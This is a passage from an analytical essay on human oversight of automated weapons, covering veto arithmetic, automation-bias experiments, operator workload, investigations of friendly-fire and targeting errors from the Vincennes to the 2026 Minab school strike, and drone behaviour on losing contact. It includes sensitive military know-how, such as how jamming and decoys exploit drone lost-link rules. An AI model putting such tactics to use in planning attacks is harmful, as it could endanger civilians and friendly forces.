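Operators also veto correct engagements. If the first operator wrongly vetoes 5% of the 980 correct ones, 49 real attackers go unengaged in exchange for the 16 wrong attacks prevented. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of errors the operator catches and v the share of correct engagements the operator vetoes. As before, C is the harm from hitting a harmless target and L the harm from letting an attacker through. The veto does more good than harm when

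c × e × C > v × (1 − e) × L.

With these numbers, hitting a harmless target has to be about 3 times as bad as letting an attacker through. For the operator who catches only 10% of errors and also vetoes 5% of correct engagements, it has to be about 25 times as bad.

A better machine makes the veto less useful. If the machine errs in only 0.2% of engagements, the 80% operator prevents fewer than 2 wrong attacks per 1,000 and stops about 50 correct ones, so the ratio of correct attacks stopped to wrong attacks prevented rises to about 31. However, L can be very small for a planned strike, where a mistaken veto may only mean attacking tomorrow. A veto may therefore be well worth having for a planned strike on a depot, even if it is hard to justify on a ship under missile attack.

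Operators may wrongly veto machines more often as the machines learn their own tactics. Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013) warn in *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, a paper on commanding teams of uncrewed vehicles, that operators may misread new but correct behaviour and interrupt it. They cite a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov in which automated diagnosis of psychological conditions was more accurate than clinicians when it worked alone, but accuracy fell when clinicians applied its output themselves. Diagnosis is very different from air defence, but the study shows that adding a human check doesn't always reduce error.

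### How people respond to a machine's advice

The catch rate in this calculation depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. This bias is one explanation for why American Patriot crews attacked friendly aircraft in 2003. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's good advice, which leads to wrong vetoes.

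*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest relevant experiment, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had to use an aircraft's features to identify whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each respondent saw ten partly obscured aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their own answer.

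People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted switches toward both right and wrong advice, so the rates measure reliance, not necessarily error. On average, respondents identified only 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, and people who do that badly have good reason to take advice.

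*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later repeated the experiment with future officers. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for civilians. Counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

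The lower rate is good news for armies, but it does not mean that cadets catch 92% of a machine's errors. A cadet who had already misidentified the aircraft, and then received the same wrong answer from the AI, had no correct answer to abandon and so apparently did not count as biased. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not show that military training caused the difference. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had made AI advice much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice stage against the civilians' 52%. The adjustment for practice scores deals with some of this, but cadets may differ from other students in ways the survey did not measure.

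The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds with AI advice, about the same as civilians. The figure is hard to interpret as a measure of aversion to AI. The advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, so the figure would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. The count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

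An earlier experiment came closer to a real weapon, a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that the US Navy was developing so that controllers could redirect it in flight. The Navy expected up to 128 missiles in one strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students a printed table of missiles and targets and asked which missile to divert to a target that had just appeared. Each student did this once with the computer's ranking of the candidate missiles and once without. For half of the students, the computer's top recommendation was wrong because its formula could not take an intelligence report into account.

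Recommendations made the students faster, whether the advice was right or wrong, but not more accurate overall. Students gave significantly more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was correct (p = 0.024). They had the information they needed to reject the bad advice, like an officer who knows about a relief flight that is missing from the targeting software's data. The students were undergraduates working on paper, so the size of the effect may differ for trained missile controllers.

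Only one of these experiments involved a veto. In Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, twelve people, recruited for their military, piloting or drone experience, each supervised four simulated armed drones sent to destroy air defences. In the most automated of the four software versions, the computer armed and fired the weapons once a drone was at its planned target within its time window. A coloured box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so that the operator could veto the strike. Operators with this version showed signs of automation bias. The evidence is thin, with twelve participants and four versions, but the signs appeared even though 30 seconds is fairly generous by the standards of missile defence.

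### Rare errors and long watches

These experiments probably overstate how well people catch machine errors. The aircraft surveys gave wrong advice about half the time, whereas an operator who sees ten engagements a month with a weapon that errs in 2% of them would meet an error about once every five months. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The 80% catch rate in the veto calculation may therefore be hardest to reach with the accurate machines that armed forces would be willing to field.

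People also become less attentive during long watches. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint signals from submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for up to two hours and pressed a key whenever it made one of its rare double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. A supervisor whose only job is to spot the machine's occasional mistake has a similar task, but a wrong target is often much less obvious than a double jump.

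Shorter shifts reduce fatigue but not excessive trust, since a rested operator can still assume that the machine is right. Crews therefore also need to keep practising how to detect errors, because real ones are rare.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

Armed forces want one person to control many drones, partly to save on crews. A simple estimate of how many drones one operator can manage uses the time each drone can run without attention (N) and the time the operator needs to deal with it (I). While one drone runs alone, the operator can deal with N / I others, so the limit is N / I + 1. If each drone can run for 8 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can manage 9.

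This estimate assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice drones wait, because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem. Adding an average wait of 1 minute to each minute of attention lowers the estimate to 8 / 2 + 1, or 5 drones. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found in their simulation that counting waiting times cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Drones waited mainly because operators lost track of the situation.

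A veto design should reduce waiting, since the drones act without being told. Even so, Cummings and Mitchell's prediction of how many drones one operator could control fell by 36% once they counted the time lost before operators noticed that something needed their attention. This delay is particularly dangerous in a veto design because the weapon fires in the meantime.

For the operator of armed drones, the number of decisions matters more than the number of aircraft. Suppose each drone asks for approval about twice an hour at random moments, and the operator needs 1 minute for each request. By the standard formula for a single queue, a request waits about 15 seconds on average with 10 drones and about 60 seconds with 20. Doubling the drones quadruples the wait, even though the operator is still idle a third of the time with 20 drones. Requests also cluster in real operations because several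 drones may find the same convoy, so the waits would often be longer.

The safe ratio of operators to weapons depends on what the weapons are doing. One person might supervise 20 drones on the way to an area but only 2 while they attack. Planners can allow for this by bringing in more operators before the attack begins or by limiting how many drones may request approval at once.

### Interface remedies and the evidence for them

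The Department of Defense requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. In practice, operators should be able to halt the weapon from any screen and see confirmation that it has stopped. Training alone does not make up for a poor interface. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

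One common proposal is to show the operator the machine's uncertainty. An operator who sees only "missile launcher" on the screen has little reason to look again, but "missile launcher 60%, crane lorry 35%" gives them one. In the experiment with four simulated drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that operators tended to treat all probabilities alike when the display did not show uncertainty visually. This is evidence of the problem, but it doesn't show that a better display solves it.

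The West Point study gives some indirect support. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way, while the civilians switched at about the same rate either way. So people with the right background can respond to information about reliability. But the advice was wrong equally often under both descriptions, so paying attention to them could not have made the cadets more accurate. Likewise, a real weapon whose software reports 95% confidence when it is right only 80% of the time would make operators less careful.

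Another remedy is to make operators judge the target before they see the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs push people to engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow. In the two aircraft surveys, everyone already gave an answer before receiving advice, so the automation bias they found occurred even with this remedy in place. The surveys had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so their results don't establish how much the order helps. An independent first judgement also takes time. The surveys allowed 7 or 10 seconds, which fits into the 46 seconds of the slower missile but not into the one second of the faster one.

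Designers can also withhold the recommendation. After the Tomahawk experiment, Cummings and Guerlain kept the software that worked out which missiles could reach the new target, a tedious search with clear rules, but removed the ranking, so the controller had to compare the remaining missiles. Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment, which they cite, supports this choice. Pilots dealing with ice in flight did better with a computer's advice than without it when the advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended displays that present information over those that recommend an action, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Withholding the recommendation does slow the decision, since the Tomahawk recommendations saved time.

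Rehearsing machine failures is probably the best way to deal with rare errors. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although many still did not check enough. The right number of rehearsed failures is hard to find, because a crew that sees the machine fail every day in training may distrust it and veto correct engagements.

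Lange and colleagues suggest reducing wrong vetoes by training machines to imitate human operators before having them improve through practice. In the work they describe, software trained this way performed as well as or better than software that had learned from practice alone, and it kept recognisable human habits. They expect operators to trust such behaviour more easily, but they did not test whether operators would interrupt it less. The drawback is that an enemy may also find familiar behaviour easier to predict.

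### When approval becomes a formality

Many critics of these weapons argue that a human who approves targets under pressure is only formally approving the machine's decision. The criticism has merit, because requests can arrive faster than an officer can check them. If an officer receives 60 requests an hour and a proper check takes 90 seconds, checking them all would take 90 minutes. The officer must either let some requests expire or approve some without a proper check.

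The reply is that commanders choose this workload and can change it. With three officers, each would spend 30 minutes per hour checking. Planners could also have the software hold back weak matches, or have a second officer check only targets near homes and roads. Designers could disable the approval button until the operator opens the target's image.

These measures require people and time, and forces buy the software largely to save both. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System to help identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If the two handled similar numbers of targets, each person using Maven was responsible for about 100 times as many. A force that wants careful approvals has to use some of the staff it saves to check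 the targets.

A good interface cannot make up for orders to accept weak evidence. Press reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to review suspects identified by Lavender, a system that searched databases for suspected fighters in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think this claim was probably wrong and attribute the use of Lavender to the levels of confidence commanders had accepted. If they are right, more review time would not have fixed the main problem, because an operator could check carefully and still approve a target that met a low standard.

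Adding officers does not help against a missile that leaves one second for a decision, so a force has to rely on preset limits, earlier detection and the ability to halt the system. For slower engagements, a commander can test whether approval has become a formality by mixing false targets into exercises and counting how many the crew approves. If the crew approves 9 out of 10, it catches only 10% of them, and the commander should reduce its workload or stop counting its approval as a safeguard.

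## Four wartime mistakes and where control failed

Exercises leave out the fear and confusion of combat, so a crew that catches false targets in training may still miss a real error. Investigations of mistaken attacks give some idea of what happens under that pressure. In three of four American cases spanning 38 years, air-defence crews shot down an airliner or friendly jets. In the fourth, missiles destroyed an Iranian school that planners had listed as a military site. The Pentagon finished its inquiry into the first case in under seven weeks and published much of it, but it has not published its report on the school, so the account of that attack is much less certain.

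### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed those minutes from the ship's Aegis tapes, which recorded the radar data and every button the operators pressed.

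The ship's radar picked up the airliner 87 kilometres away at 10:17 Iranian time. Two minutes later the crew began sending radio warnings. At about 10:20 an IFF console briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and word of an F-14 spread through the control room. A minute later Captain Will Rogers told his superiors that he would fire at 37 kilometres unless the aircraft turned away. They agreed, but told him to warn it first.

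Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 37 kilometres away, because his crew had detected no radar signals from it that would confirm the threat. When it was less than 28 kilometres away, he heard reports that it was diving towards the ship. He gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report.

| | Data on the Aegis tapes | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A steady IFF code of a kind that civil and military aircraft both use | An F-14, after a single military code that never reappeared |
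| Altitude | A continuous climb, to about 4,100 metres when the missiles hit | A rapid descent during the final approach |
| Speed | About 700 kilometres per hour near the end | Increasing, as if for an attack |
| Course | Inside its assigned airway, some 6 or 7 kilometres from the centre line | Out of the airway and into an attack position |

The radar and the computer had the correct altitude throughout, but the reports that reached the captain were wrong. A petty officer kept reporting over an internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Medical officers who studied the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, in which a person who is sure an attack is under way rejects data that don't fit. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the screen in front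 of him, and said afterwards that he "had no reason to doubt them". Captain Rogers was following the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude in real time.

The false F-14 identification had a more technical cause. The operator had set the IFF equipment to query aircraft at the distance of the airport, and someone had to change the setting by hand for it to follow the airliner. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The console may therefore have picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas after the airliner had taken off.

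Several controls should have caught these errors. The crew sent warnings on the military and international distress frequencies, but the airliner did not answer. Five days earlier, the regional command had for the first time sent its ships the airline schedules, which listed Flight 655 for 9:50, but the flight left 27 minutes late and so did not match the timetable. Rogers also needed his superiors' approval, but they based it on his crew's mistaken identification, and their staff kept the airline schedules in a different room.

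Rogers had also unintentionally weakened supervision of the operators by moving his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and leaving a less experienced officer to supervise them. General George Crist, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that this removed a "double check" on the operators' reports.

Crist and his superior, Admiral William Crowe, disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. Rogers had earlier refused his adviser's request to fire at 37 kilometres, which lends some support to Crist's view. But the aircraft was also much closer when Rogers changed his mind, and nobody can separate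 the effect of the distance from that of the false report.

Crowe and Crist both judged that Rogers had acted reasonably given what he knew. He was also following rules that commanders had revised after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* with missiles in May 1987, killing 37 sailors. The new rules stressed that a captain did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. This lowered the threshold for firing without giving crews a better way to recognise an airliner.

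In automatic mode, Aegis would not have fired on the airliner, which was climbing, under a doctrine statement that required the track to be descending. It could still have fired if the statement had required only a closing course and no friendly IFF reply.

Crowe recommended that the large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that a senior officer confirm any important report arriving just before the captain fires. The Navy later began a research programme on tactical decisions under stress. These remedies address how people handled the data, which makes sense because Crowe also found that Aegis had performed as designed.

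### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. This time the machine's classification was wrong, and the crews had few ways to check it.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British defence ministry's 2004 accident report, the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

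The computer had applied its rules correctly, but the rules were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only the types Iraq was likely to have, so a descending jet could match the rules. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The battery had also not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that might have identified the aircraft.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, in which the Tornado might have shown up as one of many aircraft going home. The British investigators thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited longer, but waiting was hard because the crew believed a missile was about to hit them.

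Ten days later, on April 2, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Crews had mistaken a radar track for a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, Patriot units had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado was shot down. When the track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to "ready", intending to prepare for a shot. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

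In Scharre's account, taking the system out of standby was the last step that required a human, and the officer did it without intending to approve an attack. He probably needed a clearer mode display more than extra time.

A US Air Force F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery during the war, without killing anyone, which is why some accounts list three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot and others list two.

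The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed poor combat identification, batteries that did not receive data from other sensors, and largely automatic operation. It noted that the Army had taught operators to trust the software. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The board called the long-standing identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and wondered why nobody had properly fixed it, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

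An automatic mode makes sense if dozens of ballistic missiles may arrive together. In Iraq the missiles came in small numbers, while many friendly aircraft were flying. The crews were using a mode suited to a different kind of war, and commanders could have seen that in advance.

Automation bias only partly explains the two shootdowns, though it is often cited as the cause. The battery crew that fired at the Tornado saw an icon for a hostile missile, got no IFF reply and had no wider air picture, so they had almost no contrary evidence to ignore. Warning such a crew not to trust the computer would have done little good without also giving them a working data link.

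Training mattered too. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

The general in charge of the Army's air and missile defence centre asked for a separate assessment of human performance. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, he did so because the fratricide rate was an unacceptable 18%, or two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. With so few engagements, one mistake more or less would have changed the rate by about 9 percentage points, so it is a poor guide to how often Patriot would hit friendly aircraft in another war.

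John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, worked on the assessment. In a later paper for the think tank CNAS (2017), he argued that the Army had automated control of Patriot without working out what job this left for the operators, and had then given that job to crews with too little expertise. Supervising an automatic system takes more skill than many commanders assume, because the operator has to recognise the unusual cases when the software is wrong.

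Hawley's analysis implies that the Defense Science Board's remedy of giving operators more control helps only if they can tell a false classification from a true one. The crew that shot down the Tornado itself made the decision to fire, and a second approval button would not have helped them identify what was on their radar. The Army changed Patriot's hardware, software and procedures after the war.

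### The Gettysburg and its own strike group's jets

Shortly before midnight GMT on December 21, 2024 (December 22 in the Red Sea), another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, fired missiles at two F/A-18 fighters from the *Harry S. Truman*, the aircraft carrier it was escorting. One missile shot down the first jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. Another narrowly missed the second.

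According to Business Insider, which reviewed the Navy's investigation, the cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement attacking ships in the area. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. Sailors radio "bittersweet" to warn of possible friendly fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that commanders recognised the danger too late for that call to save the first jet.

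The mistake is easy to understand because a jet returning to a carrier flies towards the strike group and loses height, as an attacking missile may. A crew expecting missiles can't reliably tell the two apart by course and altitude alone. It also needs to know which friendly aircraft are in the air and where they are going.

A carrier strike group is well placed to know this, because the threatened ships and the aircraft belong to the same force. The carrier launches the jets and schedules their return. The *Gettysburg* had to track aircraft from one nearby ship, while an air-defence crew in Iraq had to deal with thousands of flights by several countries.

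The 152-page investigation, which the Navy released on December 4, 2025, traces the failure partly to the months before that night. Air Force Times describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, followed by several missteps within minutes. The Navy's summary cites too few opportunities for the cruiser to train with the rest of the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on board. Forceful backup means that a sailor who doubts a decision keeps objecting until someone deals with the doubt. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also describes some of the causes as systemic.

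Backup of this kind is a weak control unless the plan makes it mandatory. A junior sailor has a few seconds to contradict a captain who believes that missiles are coming. If a rule requires a second officer to check each track against the carrier's flight schedule before launch, the sailor does not need unusual courage. But the check takes time, and the crew may not have enough if the track is a real cruise missile.

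The separation between ships also mattered. If the sailors who control the jets rarely practise with those who control the missiles, they may enter a battle without knowing that they misunderstand each other's reports or that a data link drops out. Testing the cruiser's weapons alone would not reveal either problem.

The investigations into the group's deployment also covered a collision and other lost aircraft. Admiral Jim Kilby, the vice chief of naval operations, said they reinforced the need to invest in people. The Navy says it took "appropriate accountability actions". Neither statement shows whether a cruiser in the same position today would have better information about its own side's aircraft.

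### The three F-15Es over Kuwait

Just over 14 months later, the United States lost three more jets to friendly fire. The F-15Es went down over Kuwait at 11:03 p.m. Washington time on March 1, 2026, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, which were facing Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones at the time.

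An American official told the Wall Street Journal that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, although "air defences" usually suggests a missile battery on the ground. Neither government had confirmed which weapon was involved when Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* examined the case.

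In *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (September 2026), Fernando Valduga reported that Congressional Research Service figures listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses. This supports the basic account but does not establish the cause. No official findings seem to be public, and it is unclear whether the F-15Es were transmitting IFF replies, so nobody outside the inquiry can say whether a transponder, a pilot or the coordination between the two air forces was at fault.

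### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. The attack began with a record that had been wrong for years, whereas in the three earlier cases crews misjudged moving aircraft within minutes.

The fullest account is Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials, some directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Several later press reports repeat its findings, but they draw on Bloomberg and so don't independently confirm them.

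The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* dates the school's separation from the base to about 2015. By 2017, satellite images showed walls and entrances dividing it from the base, and a 2018 image showed a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a public website and appeared under its name on online maps.

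An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Planners worked from the old entry even though one part of the intelligence service had evidence against the target.

Before the attack, staff entered the site into Maven, the software the American military uses to combine intelligence and coordinate strikes. Maven included the site in its recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of targets, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

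The officials said that some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because Maven may have worked as Palantir intended while staff counted on a check it did not perform.

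On this account, AI did not create the false entry, and people working slowly by hand from only the same database could have approved the same target. The case against the software is that its speed made it easier to approve a thousand targets without looking closely at each one. An analyst with a recent image and an hour to study it would probably have questioned this target. At an hour each, 1,000 targets would take one person 100 ten-hour days, or ten people 10 days.

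CENTCOM had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, as part of wider reductions under Pete Hegseth. Nobody from any such team reviewed the school site. These reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and commanders had also chosen not to involve the teams in planning. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. It would at least have included mapping the civilians nearby, the step most likely to reveal a school.

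Human control during the attack offered little protection. Launch crews sent the missiles to coordinates that others had approved, and nothing suggests that anyone who could call them off was watching the schoolyard. Press captions from March describe two strikes about 40 minutes apart, a gap that might have allowed someone to stop the second, but witnesses interviewed by the news outlet Drop Site described explosions in quick succession.

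The total death toll also remains disputed, though the counts of children are close. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Drop Site counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian officials gave figures between 168 and 180, which nobody had independently confirmed when Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported them in March.

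The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found within days that American forces had probably carried out the strike. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require.

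By October the Pentagon's full report had been nearly complete for months, but officials planned to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Members of Congress have proposed legislation to force the report's release. As of November 22, the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which recounts reporting by The Atlantic.

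Palantir has already added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had caught some anomalies. They could help with an incorrect record, but only if the software can access the evidence that contradicts it. They would still miss a note in an unconnected system.

### The cases compared

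The table separates the two Patriot shootdowns because different controls failed in them. The entries for Minab are provisional.

| Case | Where the error began | Control that should have caught it | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | A stray IFF code, then false reports of a dive | The air-defence adviser's check of the altitude | He trusted the reports and did not look at his screen |
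| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | IFF and contact with headquarters | The aircraft sent no reply, and the battery lacked its communications equipment |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | A track wrongly classified as a ballistic missile | Launchers kept on standby | An order to make them ready let the automatic mode fire |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | A crew that took friendly jets for missiles | Knowledge of the strike group's own flights, and objections from the crew | Ships had trained together too little, equipment failed and nobody objected forcefully enough |
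| Minab, 2026 | An outdated entry in the target database | A check against recent images and a review of civilian harm | Planners were short of time, and the reviewers had no part in the planning |

In most of these cases somebody had, or could have had, the information that would have prevented the attack. The *Vincennes* had the correct altitude, the *Truman* had its jets' positions, and an analyst had noticed the changes at Minab. This is a good argument for getting information to the person who decides, but a weaker one for adding another approval, since an extra approver who sees the same wrong label will probably agree with it.

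But these four cases are all failures, so they cannot show how well built-in controls work. The same four failures would result if crews started about 400 wrong attacks and the controls stopped 99% of them, or if crews started only four and the controls stopped none.

Crews also correctly left alone a very large number of harmless aircraft. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air-traffic control centre in one week of July 1988. The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft in Iraq flew 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, which gave the batteries millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With so many encounters, even a very rare error would eventually kill someone.

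These cases also can't show whether humans or machines make fewer mistakes. People made the final decision in most of them, but that is true of most attacks. A fair comparison would need the error rates of both under similar conditions, counting failures to stop an attacker, like the *Stark*'s, as well as mistaken attacks, like the *Vincennes*'s.

Investigators occasionally record cases in which forces could have fired but didn't. The day before the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, the USS *Halsey* warned away an Iranian F-14 without firing. In June 1988 the USS *Halyburton* challenged a British Airways flight, which turned as instructed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. A warning that prevents an attack can still put passengers in danger. Most such cases leave little trace. The third jet that the *Gettysburg* targeted is probably in the public record only because the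 ship had fired at two others.

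## What the weapon does when contact is lost

The *Gettysburg*'s crew could hold fire on the third jet because the missiles were on their own ship. A pilot 10 kilometres from a drone can stop its attack only if the order reaches the drone. Lost link is the state in which an uncrewed system can no longer receive orders or report to its operator. Hills, distance, broken antennas and enemy jamming can all cause it. The operator can then no longer approve, veto or halt an attack, so someone has to decide beforehand what the weapon will do if the link is lost.

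### A channel the enemy can reach

Jamming tends to be strongest when the operator most needs the link. In clear air, a radio signal weakens roughly with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot flies a drone towards a tank 10 kilometres away, and the tank carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals equally strongly. At 500 metres from the tank, the jammer's signal is about 360 times stronger. Better antennas and rapid changes of frequency help the pilot, but the drone is still flying towards the jammer, and the pilot may not see that the target is wrong until the last few hundred metres.

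An enemy may also try to imitate the operator, for example by sending a false order to break off. Cryptography can stop most of this. If every order carries a running number and a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, an enemy can neither forge an order nor replay an old one. However, a crew that loads the wrong key locks itself out. Cryptography doesn't prevent jamming, so jamming a well-designed link is easier than imitating its operator. Some channels lack even basic protection. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian attack drone's video feed that Russian forces had intercepted. Watching a feed is much easier than taking over the drone, but the interception shows that the enemy may also be on the channel.

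The drone's receiver detects the same loss of signal whether the cause is a jammer, a hill or the pilot's death, so engineers have to set one rule for all three. If the drone continues its attack unless the operator orders it to stop, the attack goes ahead when the link fails. If it needs a steady signal to continue, losing the link ends the attack, and a cheap jammer can then protect any target.

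### Return, wait, land, continue or search

| Behaviour after losing contact | Error it risks | What an enemy can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | A real target escapes, or friendly air defences take the armed drone for an attacker | Jam to protect the target, then follow the drone to its launch site |
| Circle and wait | The target leaves, or the approval goes out of date | Jam until the fuel runs out, or shoot the drone down |
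| Land or disarm | A real target escapes, and explosive may be left where people find it | Collect the drone and reuse it |
| Continue to the approved target | An attack that was right at approval is wrong by impact | Move a decoy or a civilian into the drone's path |
| Search for a new target | The drone attacks something no human chose | Set out decoys, or jam the drone while it is near the wrong people |

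Engineers can combine these behaviours. A drone might circle for five minutes, then return if it has the fuel and disarm itself if it does not.

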